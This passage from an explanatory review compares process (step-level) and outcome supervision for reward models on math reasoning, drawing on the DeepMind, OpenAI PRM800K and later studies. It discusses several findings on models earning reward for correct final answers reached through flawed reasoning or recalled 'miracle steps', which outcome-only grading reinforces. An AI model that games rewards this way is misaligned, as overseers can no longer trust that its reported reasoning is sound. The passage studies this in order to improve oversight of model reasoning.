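DeepMind's earlier experiments on GSM8K found almost no difference between the two kinds of reward model. Uesato and colleagues trained a generator to imitate the dataset's written solutions, then sampled 96 solutions per problem. Majority voting gave a final-answer error rate of 22.3%. Weighting the votes with an ORM reduced this to 14.8%, and weighting them with a PRM reduced it to 14.1%. The PRM's advantage amounts to about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

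DeepMind also did what OpenAI left for later and trained the generator against each reward model. In the ORM version, the generator wrote 96 full solutions to each problem and learned to imitate the one with the highest score. In the PRM version, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best, and continued from there until it had a complete solution to imitate. These are the final-answer errors, where lower is better:

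| Generator | Single answer | Majority voting | Reward-model vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Also trained against the ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| Also trained against the PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

With either kind of voting, the two trained generators performed almost equally well. When each gave a single answer, the ORM-trained generator did better by 3.2 points, or about 42 problems, so in this setting step supervision had a small positive alignment tax compared with outcome supervision. The search procedures also differed, with one choosing whole solutions and the other single steps, so the reward models may not account for the whole difference.

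OpenAI attributed the apparent conflict between the two studies to the amount of supervision. In its small-scale experiments, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision pulled ahead as the number of labelled solutions grew. The tie in DeepMind's study is roughly what this trend would predict, because DeepMind had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while its ORM learned from 96 samples for each of 7,118 training problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions.

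The explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways that could also produce a tie. DeepMind started its PRM from the trained ORM, which would make the two behave alike. GSM8K is also much easier than MATH, and DeepMind's ORM had already learned much of the information in the step labels without training on them. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Deciding between these explanations would require varying the amount of human step labelling on GSM8K, which neither paper does.

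The papers also seem to contradict each other about which method needs less data. Uesato and colleagues wrote that outcome supervision gave similar final-answer errors "with less label supervision". Lightman and colleagues said the same study found that process supervision reached similar results "with less data".

DeepMind's statement is about training the generator, before any reward model is used. One generator was trained to imitate full written solutions, which contain hundreds of tokens per question. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision. Another was trained on questions with only a final answer, one to four tokens long, and learned from its own successful attempts. With majority voting, their error rates were 22.3% and 23.5%, respectively. In this comparison, outcome supervision clearly used less human-written material.

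OpenAI didn't specify which of DeepMind's comparisons it meant. The best fit is the one between reward models, where the PRM's 1,560 labeled solutions are far fewer than the ORM's 680,000. But because DeepMind's PRM began as a copy of the ORM, it had effectively learned from both sets. People also had to read all 1,560 solutions, while a computer graded the 680,000. DeepMind's results show that a small number of step labels can slightly improve an existing ORM, which is a weaker finding than OpenAI's summary suggests.

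### Counting the tax

OpenAI demonstrated a negative performance tax in a narrow sense. Given the same generator and number of samples, the PRM selected more correct answers than the ORM. The result also holds when the tax is measured as extra compute at the time of use, the unit Leike proposed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The PRM's best score is well above the ORM's, so it needs fewer samples to match the ORM.

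Both systems use far more compute than a generator that answers once. By Leike's reckoning, writing 1,860 answers instead of one is a tax of 185,900%. The extra compute doesn't affect a comparison between the two reward models because both require it, but it would matter to a company deciding whether to use either.

Lightman went further in his talk at OpenAI's forum, saying that with step-level supervision the model "performs better than if we just do end-to-end optimization". End-to-end optimization would mean training the generator on final answers, and OpenAI's paper reports no such experiment. Later in the talk he said that how to use the step labels to train models that write better solutions in the first place was an open question. In the closest evidence available in 2023, from DeepMind, step supervision tied or did slightly worse.

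The score also counts only final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck got full credit, while a sound argument with an error in the last line got none. The experiment therefore measured the first of the five benefits OpenAI claimed but not the other four, including trace error, which DeepMind had measured.

The cost of labelling is also part of the development tax. Lightman told the forum that a million labels were "really expensive" and that OpenAI could afford to run the full process only once with GPT-4. The paper gives no price. In the PRM800K record described earlier, the labeller spent about four and a half minutes on one solution. If that were typical, the roughly 100,000 solutions would have taken about 7,600 hours of work by people with advanced training in mathematics or physics. Outcome supervision could use the existing answer key for MATH.

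A high fixed cost need not prevent adoption. Leike argued that most of the expense of aligning a model doesn't depend on the model's size, so it shrinks in relative terms as models grow. OpenAI also released its labels for others to use. But the cost makes OpenAI's result less surprising, because the better reward model was trained on feedback that was much more expensive to collect.

When OpenAI announced the result, some readers objected that the experiments were about capability and related to safety only by analogy. A PRM that catches an algebra mistake resembles an overseer who catches an AI system planning something harmful, but the experiments didn't involve a model with a reason to deceive anyone or a chance to exploit its reward. It isn't clear what a misaligned solution to a school mathematics problem would be, other than a wrong one.

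The best reply is that OpenAI's argument was about incentives. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post, argues that some alignment techniques could raise capabilities enough that developers who care only about capability would choose them over methods that offer similar gains without the safety benefit. On this view, a capability experiment is the right one to run, because everyone already expects the alignment technique to improve safety but is unsure whether anyone will use it.

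This partly answers the objection by explaining why OpenAI measured correct answers, but it assumes the safety benefit that critics wanted to see tested. Developers would also lose their selfish reason to pay for step labels if a cheaper method, such as outcome supervision, performed equally well. It is also hard to observe whether the incentive worked. According to a comment under *The case for a negative alignment tax*, it is unclear from the public documentation for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, whether the company used process supervision.

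### Step labels in statistical theory

Outcome supervision is more likely to catch up with step supervision if step labels have no built-in statistical advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that any such advantage is limited under certain conditions.

They model a solution as a sequence of H steps, each with its own hidden reward. Process supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total. A learner with totals alone can look for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then treat these estimates as if someone had supplied step labels. Jia and colleagues showed that when the learner uses the estimates to predict a generator's average total reward, the error is at most of the order of

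H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here n is the number of solutions with outcome labels, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C, which measures how well the training data cover what the generator does, is the largest ratio of how often the generator takes a given step in a given situation to how often the training data contain that step there.

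It is surprising that this works, because an estimated reward could be too high for one step and too low for the next, leaving the total correct. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same intermediate situation. If many beginnings lead to that situation and many endings follow it, errors in the beginnings can't cancel against every possible ending, so some totals will be wrong and the learner will detect this.

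The bound grows polynomially with the number of steps, whereas earlier reasoning had suggested that the disadvantage of having only outcomes might grow exponentially. Polynomial growth can still be large: with everything else fixed, keeping the bound constant requires n to grow with H³, so doubling the length of solutions requires eight times as many solutions. The number needed may be lower in practice because the bound is an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't rule out differences of the size OpenAI found.

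Mathematics written by a language model also fits the assumptions poorly. If the situation is all the text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in token-by-token generation their measure of coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions, which can be exponentially worse. Another assumption is that the outcome is the sum of step rewards. An answer key satisfies it if the last step carries the entire reward, but then the step rewards don't show whether earlier steps were sound. The theorem is about reaching good outcomes, so a learner could satisfy it and still approve the bad marble solution.

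Three of the same researchers, with Fan Chen, found a much larger advantage for step feedback in a different setting, where learners must gather their own data by trying things out. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when good coverage is possible. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With feedback on each step, it grows roughly with d². Step feedback can therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts needed even for very short tasks, but nobody has shown that mathematical reasoning resembles this problem.

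Theoretical work also tends to measure savings in examples, although developers pay for labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examines how much step labels help a learner that has a fixed number of example solutions and must learn to judge whether a solution reaches the right answer. Its running example is a legal-compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps. Process supervision requires a judgement on each step, while outcome supervision requires only the final verdict. If every judgement cost the same, step labels would have to cut the number of examples more than twelvefold to save money. Labelling only up to the first error, as OpenAI did, lowers that threshold.

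### Selection in 2026

By 2026, reward models trained on outcome labels had largely caught up with those trained on step labels at picking correct answers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one reward model on step labels, outcome labels, or both. The model estimates the chance that each step breaks a valid argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. These estimates carry forward to the end of the solution, so a label on the final answer can also teach the model about earlier steps.

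They tested each version at choosing among 8 to 128 solutions to the 500 MATH problems, averaged over six generators. They also tested it on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in solutions, and as a source of reward for training a generator, which they then scored on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training labels | Best-of-N | ProcessBench | Trained generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
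| Steps only | 72.0% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| Outcomes only | 74.2% | 56.2% | 61.6% |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8% | 65.4% |

Adding step labels to outcome labels improved best-of-N results by 0.2 points and error location by 9.6 points. Best-of-N is evidently a poor test of whether a reward model can assess individual steps. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba had already warned in 2025 that it can favour PRMs that mostly assess answers.

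The last column shows the results of an experiment missing from OpenAI's paper. The untrained generator scored 59.2%, and ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer checker raised this to 63.0%. Gan and colleagues added the reward model's step scores only for problems where every sampled solution had failed, since the answer checker gives no useful signal there. With a reward model trained on step labels alone, the generator scored 3.2 points below ordinary reinforcement learning, which is a positive alignment tax. With one trained on both kinds of label, it scored 2.4 points above, which is a negative tax.

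The training sets were unequal, as in 2023. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and, by default, three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. An AI judge had also removed many outcome-labelled solutions whose answer and reasoning disagreed, so their outcome labels are closer to the ones OpenAI took from its large PRM than to labels based only on the final answer.

PRM800K may also be less useful for judging answers from recent models. Gan and colleagues trained a conventional PRM on its step labels and used it to select answers from a small Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A single answer from the Qwen model was right 51.6% of the time, but the PRM's choice was right only 46.0% of the time. A conventional outcome-trained model reached 62.4%. At least part of the reason is probably that recent reasoning models often make a mistake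 and then correct it, whereas OpenAI's labellers stopped at the first error, so the PRM was trained on almost no examples of recovery.

Other recent methods that train on answer checks also select solutions well. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM from outcome labels by learning which steps caused a failure. On the same 500 problems, it had the highest average accuracy of the reward models compared across three generators, where majority voting averaged 50.2%. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains a small reasoning model to read all the candidate solutions together and pick the best one, rather than score each separately. The model was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks with automatically checked answers. It consistently beat majority voting, came close to selectors about five times its size, and also worked on solutions from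 stronger generators than those used in its training.

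## Whether step supervision produced sound reasoning behind correct answers

Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind directly measured whether the reasoning was sound. Uesato and colleagues took 200 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems built on the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and had two people check the steps. A system's trace error is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

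### Trace error in the DeepMind study

The ten systems differed mainly in how the generator learned to write solutions:

- In outcome training, the generator saw only five worked examples. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the team trained it to imitate those with the right final answer, and the cycle repeated.
- In imitation training, a form of process supervision, the generator learned from the human-written solutions in GSM8K.
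- In reward-model training, an ORM or a PRM chose which of the generator's own solutions or steps it should learn from.

At test time, each system chose one of 96 solutions by majority voting or by a reward-model vote.

| Generator's training | Selection | Trace error | Range between raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | Majority voting | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation, then outcomes | Majority voting | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
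| Imitation | Majority voting | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Outcomes | ORM | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Imitation, then outcomes | ORM | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
| Imitation | ORM | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Imitation | PRM | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Five examples, then ORM | ORM | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Imitation, then ORM | ORM | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Imitation, then PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

The low end of each range includes only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the high end includes those in which either did. The ranges are wide because raters often disagreed about solutions with correct answers.

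In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A solution from the outcome-trained generator correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get six masks a day. It then includes the nonsensical statements that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", before multiplying 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. Outcome training did not penalize these statements because it scored only the final answer.

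Uesato and colleagues picked that example because it was bad, and a reader could easily repair it. A randomly chosen example is more worrying. In the problem, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet Julia rows, and she has 80 feet to go. The solution multiplies 80 by 0.2, mistakenly gets 1.6, and concludes that the boat took on 1.6 litres. It then gives the final answer as 16, which is correct but contradicts the line above it.

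### Human-written solutions and step labels

The study is often cited as evidence that process supervision produces sounder reasoning than outcome supervision, which is a fair reading of its comparison between imitation and outcome training. With majority voting, trace error was 11.4% for imitation and 19.8% for outcome training, or about 23 and 40 solutions out of 200. The two ranges overlap, but both ends were lower for imitation. Imitation also had lower trace error when an ORM selected the solutions (4.4% against 12.4%). Final-answer error was nearly the same for the two generators, so testing answers alone would have missed the difference.

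PRMs and ORMs, however, did not clearly differ in trace error. When each selected from the imitation generator's solutions, trace error was 3.5% with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM, a difference of about two solutions in 200. The ranges, 0.5–6.5% and 0.6–8.3%, overlap almost entirely. After reward-model training the order reversed, with 3.4% for the ORM and 3.8% for the PRM, a difference of less than one solution in 200. Both differences are well within the disagreement between raters.

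OpenAI's claim of a negative alignment tax is about PRMs and ORMs, and the most relevant DeepMind result is a tie between the two. Human-written solutions had the clear advantage, but they are a different kind of supervision from marks on a model's own steps.

A developer could also get most of the benefit without either kind of step supervision. The generator that started from five examples and then trained against an ORM had a trace error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for the generator that trained directly on the answer key. In both cases, an ORM selected among the generator's solutions. The difference is surprising because the ORM learned from the same answer key and only approximates it.

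### Why the ORM checked steps

This is because DeepMind's ORM had largely learned to judge individual steps, as a PRM does. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often than with its own training labels (85% versus 77%).

Part of that gap is expected, because final-answer labels mark even the good early steps of a failed solution as incorrect. But Uesato and colleagues also checked the last step alone, where the two kinds of label differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The ORM's predictions still matched the step labels more often than the final-answer labels.

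Selecting solutions with the ORM instead of majority voting cut the imitation generator's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. This is further evidence that the ORM's scores reflected more than whether the final answer was right, since every solution counted in both figures had the right answer.

Uesato and colleagues suspected that an outcome reward model (ORM) finds it easier to learn to recognize correct steps than to work out the answer itself and compare. They warned that this may be specific to the domain. It depends on how hard the answer is to compute without the written steps, and on how rarely a wrong step leads to a right answer. Both conditions are favourable for a 2022 model and grade-school arithmetic. An ORM would be less likely to learn what a good step looks like if it were strong enough to solve the problem itself, or if bad reasoning often led to right answers.

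Sound steps also seemed to make it more useful for a system to decline questions when confidence was low. When DeepMind let its systems decline the 30% of questions where the reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the imitation generator but only threefold for the outcome-trained one. Uesato and colleagues thought the imitation generator's lower trace error might explain the difference, but they hadn't established this.

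### Harder mathematics

On harder problems, a correct answer is much weaker evidence of correct reasoning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected solutions to problems from four datasets and had people with doctoral-level mathematical training find the first error in each, if there was one. These are the results for solutions with correct final answers:

| Source of problems | Correct-answer solutions | With an error | Share |
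| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The solutions came from twelve open models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers, and avoided drawing too many from the weakest or strongest models. The percentages therefore describe this mixture, and a particular model could do better or worse. But every model had a higher error rate on harder problems, and none stood out as especially bad, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the trend.

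Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the team brought in one or two more and kept the solution only if three experts agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement. Experts disagreed more about the harder problems, so including the discarded solutions could have raised or lowered the olympiad figures.

The definition of an error may also contribute to the rise. Annotators had to count missing conditions or justifications that undermine the solution as errors, along with miscalculations and invalid deductions. An olympiad problem gives a solver more chances to guess a pattern and leave out the proof than a simple word problem does.

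Zheng and colleagues saw the results as a limitation of training that rewards only final answers. The results do show that grading only final answers would reward a lot of bad reasoning on such problems. But the study didn't compare training methods, so it can't show that outcome supervision caused the errors or that step labels would have prevented them.

The problem isn't confined to olympiads. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, had people examine answers to 2,500 science, mathematics and engineering questions. In 16.98% of the responses, the final answer was right but the derivation was flawed. In one illustration, a solution uses the formula for a circle's circumference to find the area of a circle of radius 2. It gets the right number, 4π, because the two formulas happen to agree at that radius. (This figure is a share of all responses, including wrong ones, so the share among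 correct answers must be higher.)

Automatic graders often miss these cases. Wang and colleagues reported results for eight graders on the lucky guesses in their benchmark. The best, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, judged 45.92% of them correctly, while one grader designed for checking answers judged 4.66% correctly. The benchmark is unusually hard because it contains only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B had given inconsistent verdicts in repeated trials.

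### Miracle steps

Some flawed solutions get the right answer because the model already has access to it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted flawed solutions with correct answers, produced by a small Qwen model after outcome training, into six types. One type generalizes from a few cases without proof, and another depends on numerical luck, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the working is confused or has reached a dead end, and then the correct expression appears with no derivation. DeepMind's boat solution, which jumps from 1.6 to 16, looks like an early example.

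To find out where the answers came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. They included it for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems where its solution had other kinds of flaws.

Guessing is an unlikely explanation because many of the answers were algebraic expressions or functions, and the candidate lists varied with the problem. Mang and colleagues think the model had memorized some answers during pretraining, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. Whatever its source, such a shortcut can let a model get full marks when only final answers are graded, while learning nothing about the derivation.

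They then trained the same base model with a different reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with criteria such as whether the solution rules out division by zero. A small reward model learned to use the scheme to score each whole solution from 0 to 10. Neither the scheme nor the reward model required human step labels.

Gemini also judged the results. These are the numbers of flawed solutions it found for four of the six types:

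| Flaw in a correct-answer solution | Outcome reward | Marking-scheme reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Operations used without checking their conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, but harmless errors became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which have more places for errors. The new reward also produced more correct answers on all four benchmarks, so the alignment tax was negative in this experiment. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

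One weakness is that Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and judged the final solutions. Mang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias toward their method. But they couldn't separate the value of the marking schemes from that of learning from a much stronger model. The experiment also provides little evidence about PRMs as a reward, because they didn't train a generator with one. They did test an existing PRM at detecting flawed solutions that reached correct answers, and it did considerably worse than their reward model.

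Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-OSS-120B to reward a generator. In one condition, GPT-OSS-120B rewarded any correct answer, and in the other it rewarded a correct answer only if it also judged the derivation sound. The stricter reward raised average scores from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model improved on six of seven benchmarks but lost almost ten points on a broad test of graduate-level knowledge.

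These scores measure only whether final answers are correct. They suggest that rewarding sound derivations can improve capability even when the grader misses many lucky guesses, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the generators' derivations became sounder.

### Whether outcome training improves reasoning by itself

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a good case that rewarding answers improves reasoning too. They support it with a short theorem and experiments on competition problems in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

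Suppose a generator writes many solutions to one problem, and a share *p* of them is soundly reasoned. A sound solution reaches the right answer with probability α, and an unsound one with probability β. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution's reward with this average. It makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. On average, the reward for a sound solution is (1 − p)(α − β) above μ, and the reward for an unsound one is p(α − β) below it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs. So whenever sound reasoning is more likely to succeed than unsound reasoning, training should favour it, even if no one checks the individual steps.

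For example, if half the solutions are sound, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, then the average reward is 0.6. Sound solutions average 0.3 above it and unsound ones 0.3 below.

But the theorem treats all unsound solutions as one group. In the example, 30% of them reach the right answer, and each of those earns a reward of 1, which is 0.4 above average. Training therefore reinforces these solutions and suppresses the other unsound ones. If the generator learns to reach the right answer more often through unsound reasoning, β rises and the advantage of sound reasoning shrinks. If it can recall the answer regardless of the working, as Mang and colleagues suspected, α and β may be nearly equal and the advantage almost disappears. Wen and colleagues expected β to fall during training, but they acknowledged that this assumption can fail and that training could then reinforce bad reasoning.

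The main experiment compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after outcome training. Each model attempted each problem up to 1,024 times, and a problem counted as solved only if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, as judged by a smaller DeepSeek model. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model did better at every number of attempts. When only answers were scored, the untrained model caught up as attempts increased, often through flawed reasoning. The benefit of training was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that contained many physics problems.

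Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning, which rose slowly from the start. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions, answers improved faster than reasoning.

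These results are compatible with those of Mang and colleagues, who compared outcome training with a reward for reasoning rather than with no training. Outcome training can make reasoning sounder and still leave many errors that feedback on the reasoning would remove. In the DeepMind study, adding outcome training to the imitation generator changed trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a significant difference. That generator had already learned from human solutions to easy problems, so it had less to gain than an untrained model facing AIME questions. The evidence from 2025 also relies mostly on AI judges, whereas people checked DeepMind's solutions.

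### Grading whole proofs

An answer key can't be used to grade a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and a verifier to grade them. The verifier gave 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

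A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors existed and justified the score. After they added the meta-verifier's feedback to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, according to the meta-verifier itself, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

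The generator was also rewarded for grading its own work accurately. Its proof counted for 76% of the reward and its self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof graded as perfect earned nothing, the same proof with its flaws correctly described earned 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. Before this training, the generator tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

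As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. The verifier assessed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any errors it reported. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments that reported errors, and a 1 if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

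Using a lot of computing at test time, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded the proofs, so these results are better evidence of sound reasoning than a score based on final answers.

The proof verifier is weaker evidence for step supervision in particular, because it gave one score to each proof and was not compared with a verifier trained on step labels. Process and outcome supervision also differ less for proofs. A proof is correct only if its reasoning is, so a reliable grade for the whole proof already penalizes a bad step. Step labels would add only the location of the error.

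### Steps that a computer can check

With formal proof languages, researchers can test the value of that location without human labels. In Lean, a widely used one, a proof consists of commands called tactics, each of which transforms what remains to be proved. The software checks every tactic and accepts a proof only if every tactic is valid and nothing remains unproved. An accepted proof therefore has no trace error in the formal sense, and the bad marble solution from earlier could never pass.

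Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these checks as rewards. Every tactic in a successful proof received 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error received −0.05, and the rest received −0.1. DeepMind's annotators followed the same first-error rule. Kim and Yun then subtracted the share of attempts at the theorem that succeeded from each tactic's reward. If half the attempts succeeded, tactics before the first error in a failed proof received −0.55, and the rest received −0.60. They added the result to the ordinary reward for the whole proof.

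The experiments covered two generators and two benchmarks, with 32 or 64 attempts per problem. Compared with rewarding only complete proofs, the extra feedback raised the share of problems solved by 0 to 1.4 percentage points in the eight comparisons. The variation between repeated evaluations was sometimes as large as one point, so the improvement looks real overall but small.

Locating errors may help even less than that suggests. In another version, Kim and Yun gave all tactics in a failed proof the same penalty, which removed the information about where the proof went wrong. For the generator they tested this way, results were about as good on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and about one point worse on ProofNet, which uses undergraduate mathematics. Some of the gain on MiniF2F probably came from how the method distributes reward across the text, with extra weight on the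 first word of each tactic.

Step checks in Lean also accept tactics that are valid but contribute nothing to the proof, a limitation OpenAI's labellers would have recognized. This is one reason a generator needs a reward for finishing the proof as well as for valid steps.

Formal tools can also supply training labels for a PRM. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes a dataset with step labels from Z3, an automated logic solver, and Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The labels are reliable for the formal solutions, but language models do most of their mathematical reasoning in ordinary prose.

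One way to check a generator's reasoning is to have it write a formal version of each step next to the prose, which software then checks. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that this worked badly. The formal proofs were brittle and often didn't correspond to the prose, so checking them revealed little about the reasoning a person would read. Frequent calls to the proof checker also slowed training drastically. The paper's method instead has the model write its reasoning in a simpler structured form, from which software extracts the individual claims and checks them.

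## What changes when step labels are generated automatically

After OpenAI released PRM800K, many research groups looked for a way to train PRMs without human labels. These labels are expensive, and they go out of date because newer generators make different mistakes from the version of GPT-4 that wrote the solutions in PRM800K.

### Rollout labels

The best-known substitute came in December 2023 from a group that included researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, borrowed an idea from game-playing programs, which can judge a position by playing it out many times. To label a step, they gave a language model called the completer the problem and the solution up to that step, and had it write N different endings. A computer then compared each final answer with the answer key. If k of the N endings are right, the step can get either of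 two labels:

soft label = k / N

hard label = 1 ("correct") if k ≥ 1, and 0 ("incorrect") if k = 0

Suppose the completer writes eight endings for the cookie solution with the slip 8 × 12 = 86. In seven, it divides 86 by 16 and gets about 5.4. In the eighth, it corrects the product to 96 and gets the right answer, 6 cookies each. The soft label is therefore 1/8 and the hard label is "correct", although a human labeller would have rejected the step.

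The opposite error happens on hard problems, where a correct first step gets a label of 0 if the completer can't finish the problem from there.

Both errors are common. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard rollout labels with human labels from PRM800K. They used seven models to write the endings and found agreement of only 61% to 67%. The larger general-purpose models did no better than the small mathematical ones.

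Wang and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. They labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and the automatic hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four endings per step. But GSM8K is easy, and the completer in that test had 70 billion parameters. They built the training set with a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight endings, so its labels may well be worse. The automatic labels also fit the human ones noticeably less well when the completer had not trained on the questions.

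The hard labels became less accurate when the team sampled more endings. A hard label marks a step "correct" if at least one ending succeeds, so sampling more endings makes a wrong step more likely to be labelled "correct". If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of N endings succeeds is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 34% for eight endings and 96% for 64.

Soft labels improve with more endings, but eight endings give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the soft label is typically off by about 18 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore argues that training should treat the result as a count, k successes in N tries, rather than as the true probability.

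When Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba required more than one success before labelling a step correct, their mathematics PRMs got worse at both picking answers and finding errors. The stricter threshold probably rejects too many good steps on hard problems, where even a sound start seldom leads to the right answer. However, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of PRMs for problems that include images, found that steps marked correct after very few successes behave like mislabelled ones and harm training.

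### Expected success instead of correctness

A rollout label measures how likely the completer is to succeed from a given point, which is roughly what an ORM estimates partway through a solution. The only outside information is the answer key, so this is outcome supervision even though it is called process supervision. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that learned verification can enrich a target "without changing where the target ultimately originates".

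In the bad marble solution, once the solver has added four colours to three yellow marbles and written 7, nearly every continuation will report 7, the correct answer. The nonsensical addition therefore gets a soft label close to 1. Lightman and colleagues attributed part of the ORM's weakness to solutions like this, and rollout labels also give credit to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

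Nobody reads the steps, so a good step no longer needs human endorsement. It also no longer has to meet OpenAI's requirement that a labeller be able to check it in about 30 seconds. Wang and colleagues explicitly defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", because they saw reaching a well-founded result as the purpose of reasoning.

Rollout labels do keep the advantage in credit assignment, because they show where the success rate drops. This was enough to improve answer selection: when choosing among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the Math-Shepherd PRM beat an ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points with all three generators in the main comparison. On MATH, it also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Math-Shepherd's training set being four times as large and to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and those of the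 open models they tested.

The capability half of OpenAI's claim seemed to hold without any human feedback on steps. This is a problem for the safety half, which relied on people judging the reasoning, because a developer who wanted the better scores could get them with labels from rollouts instead of human labels.

### The Alibaba comparison

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. They tested best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks, and error-finding on ProcessBench, scored by F1. F1 here is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a PRM can't score well by flagging everything or nothing.

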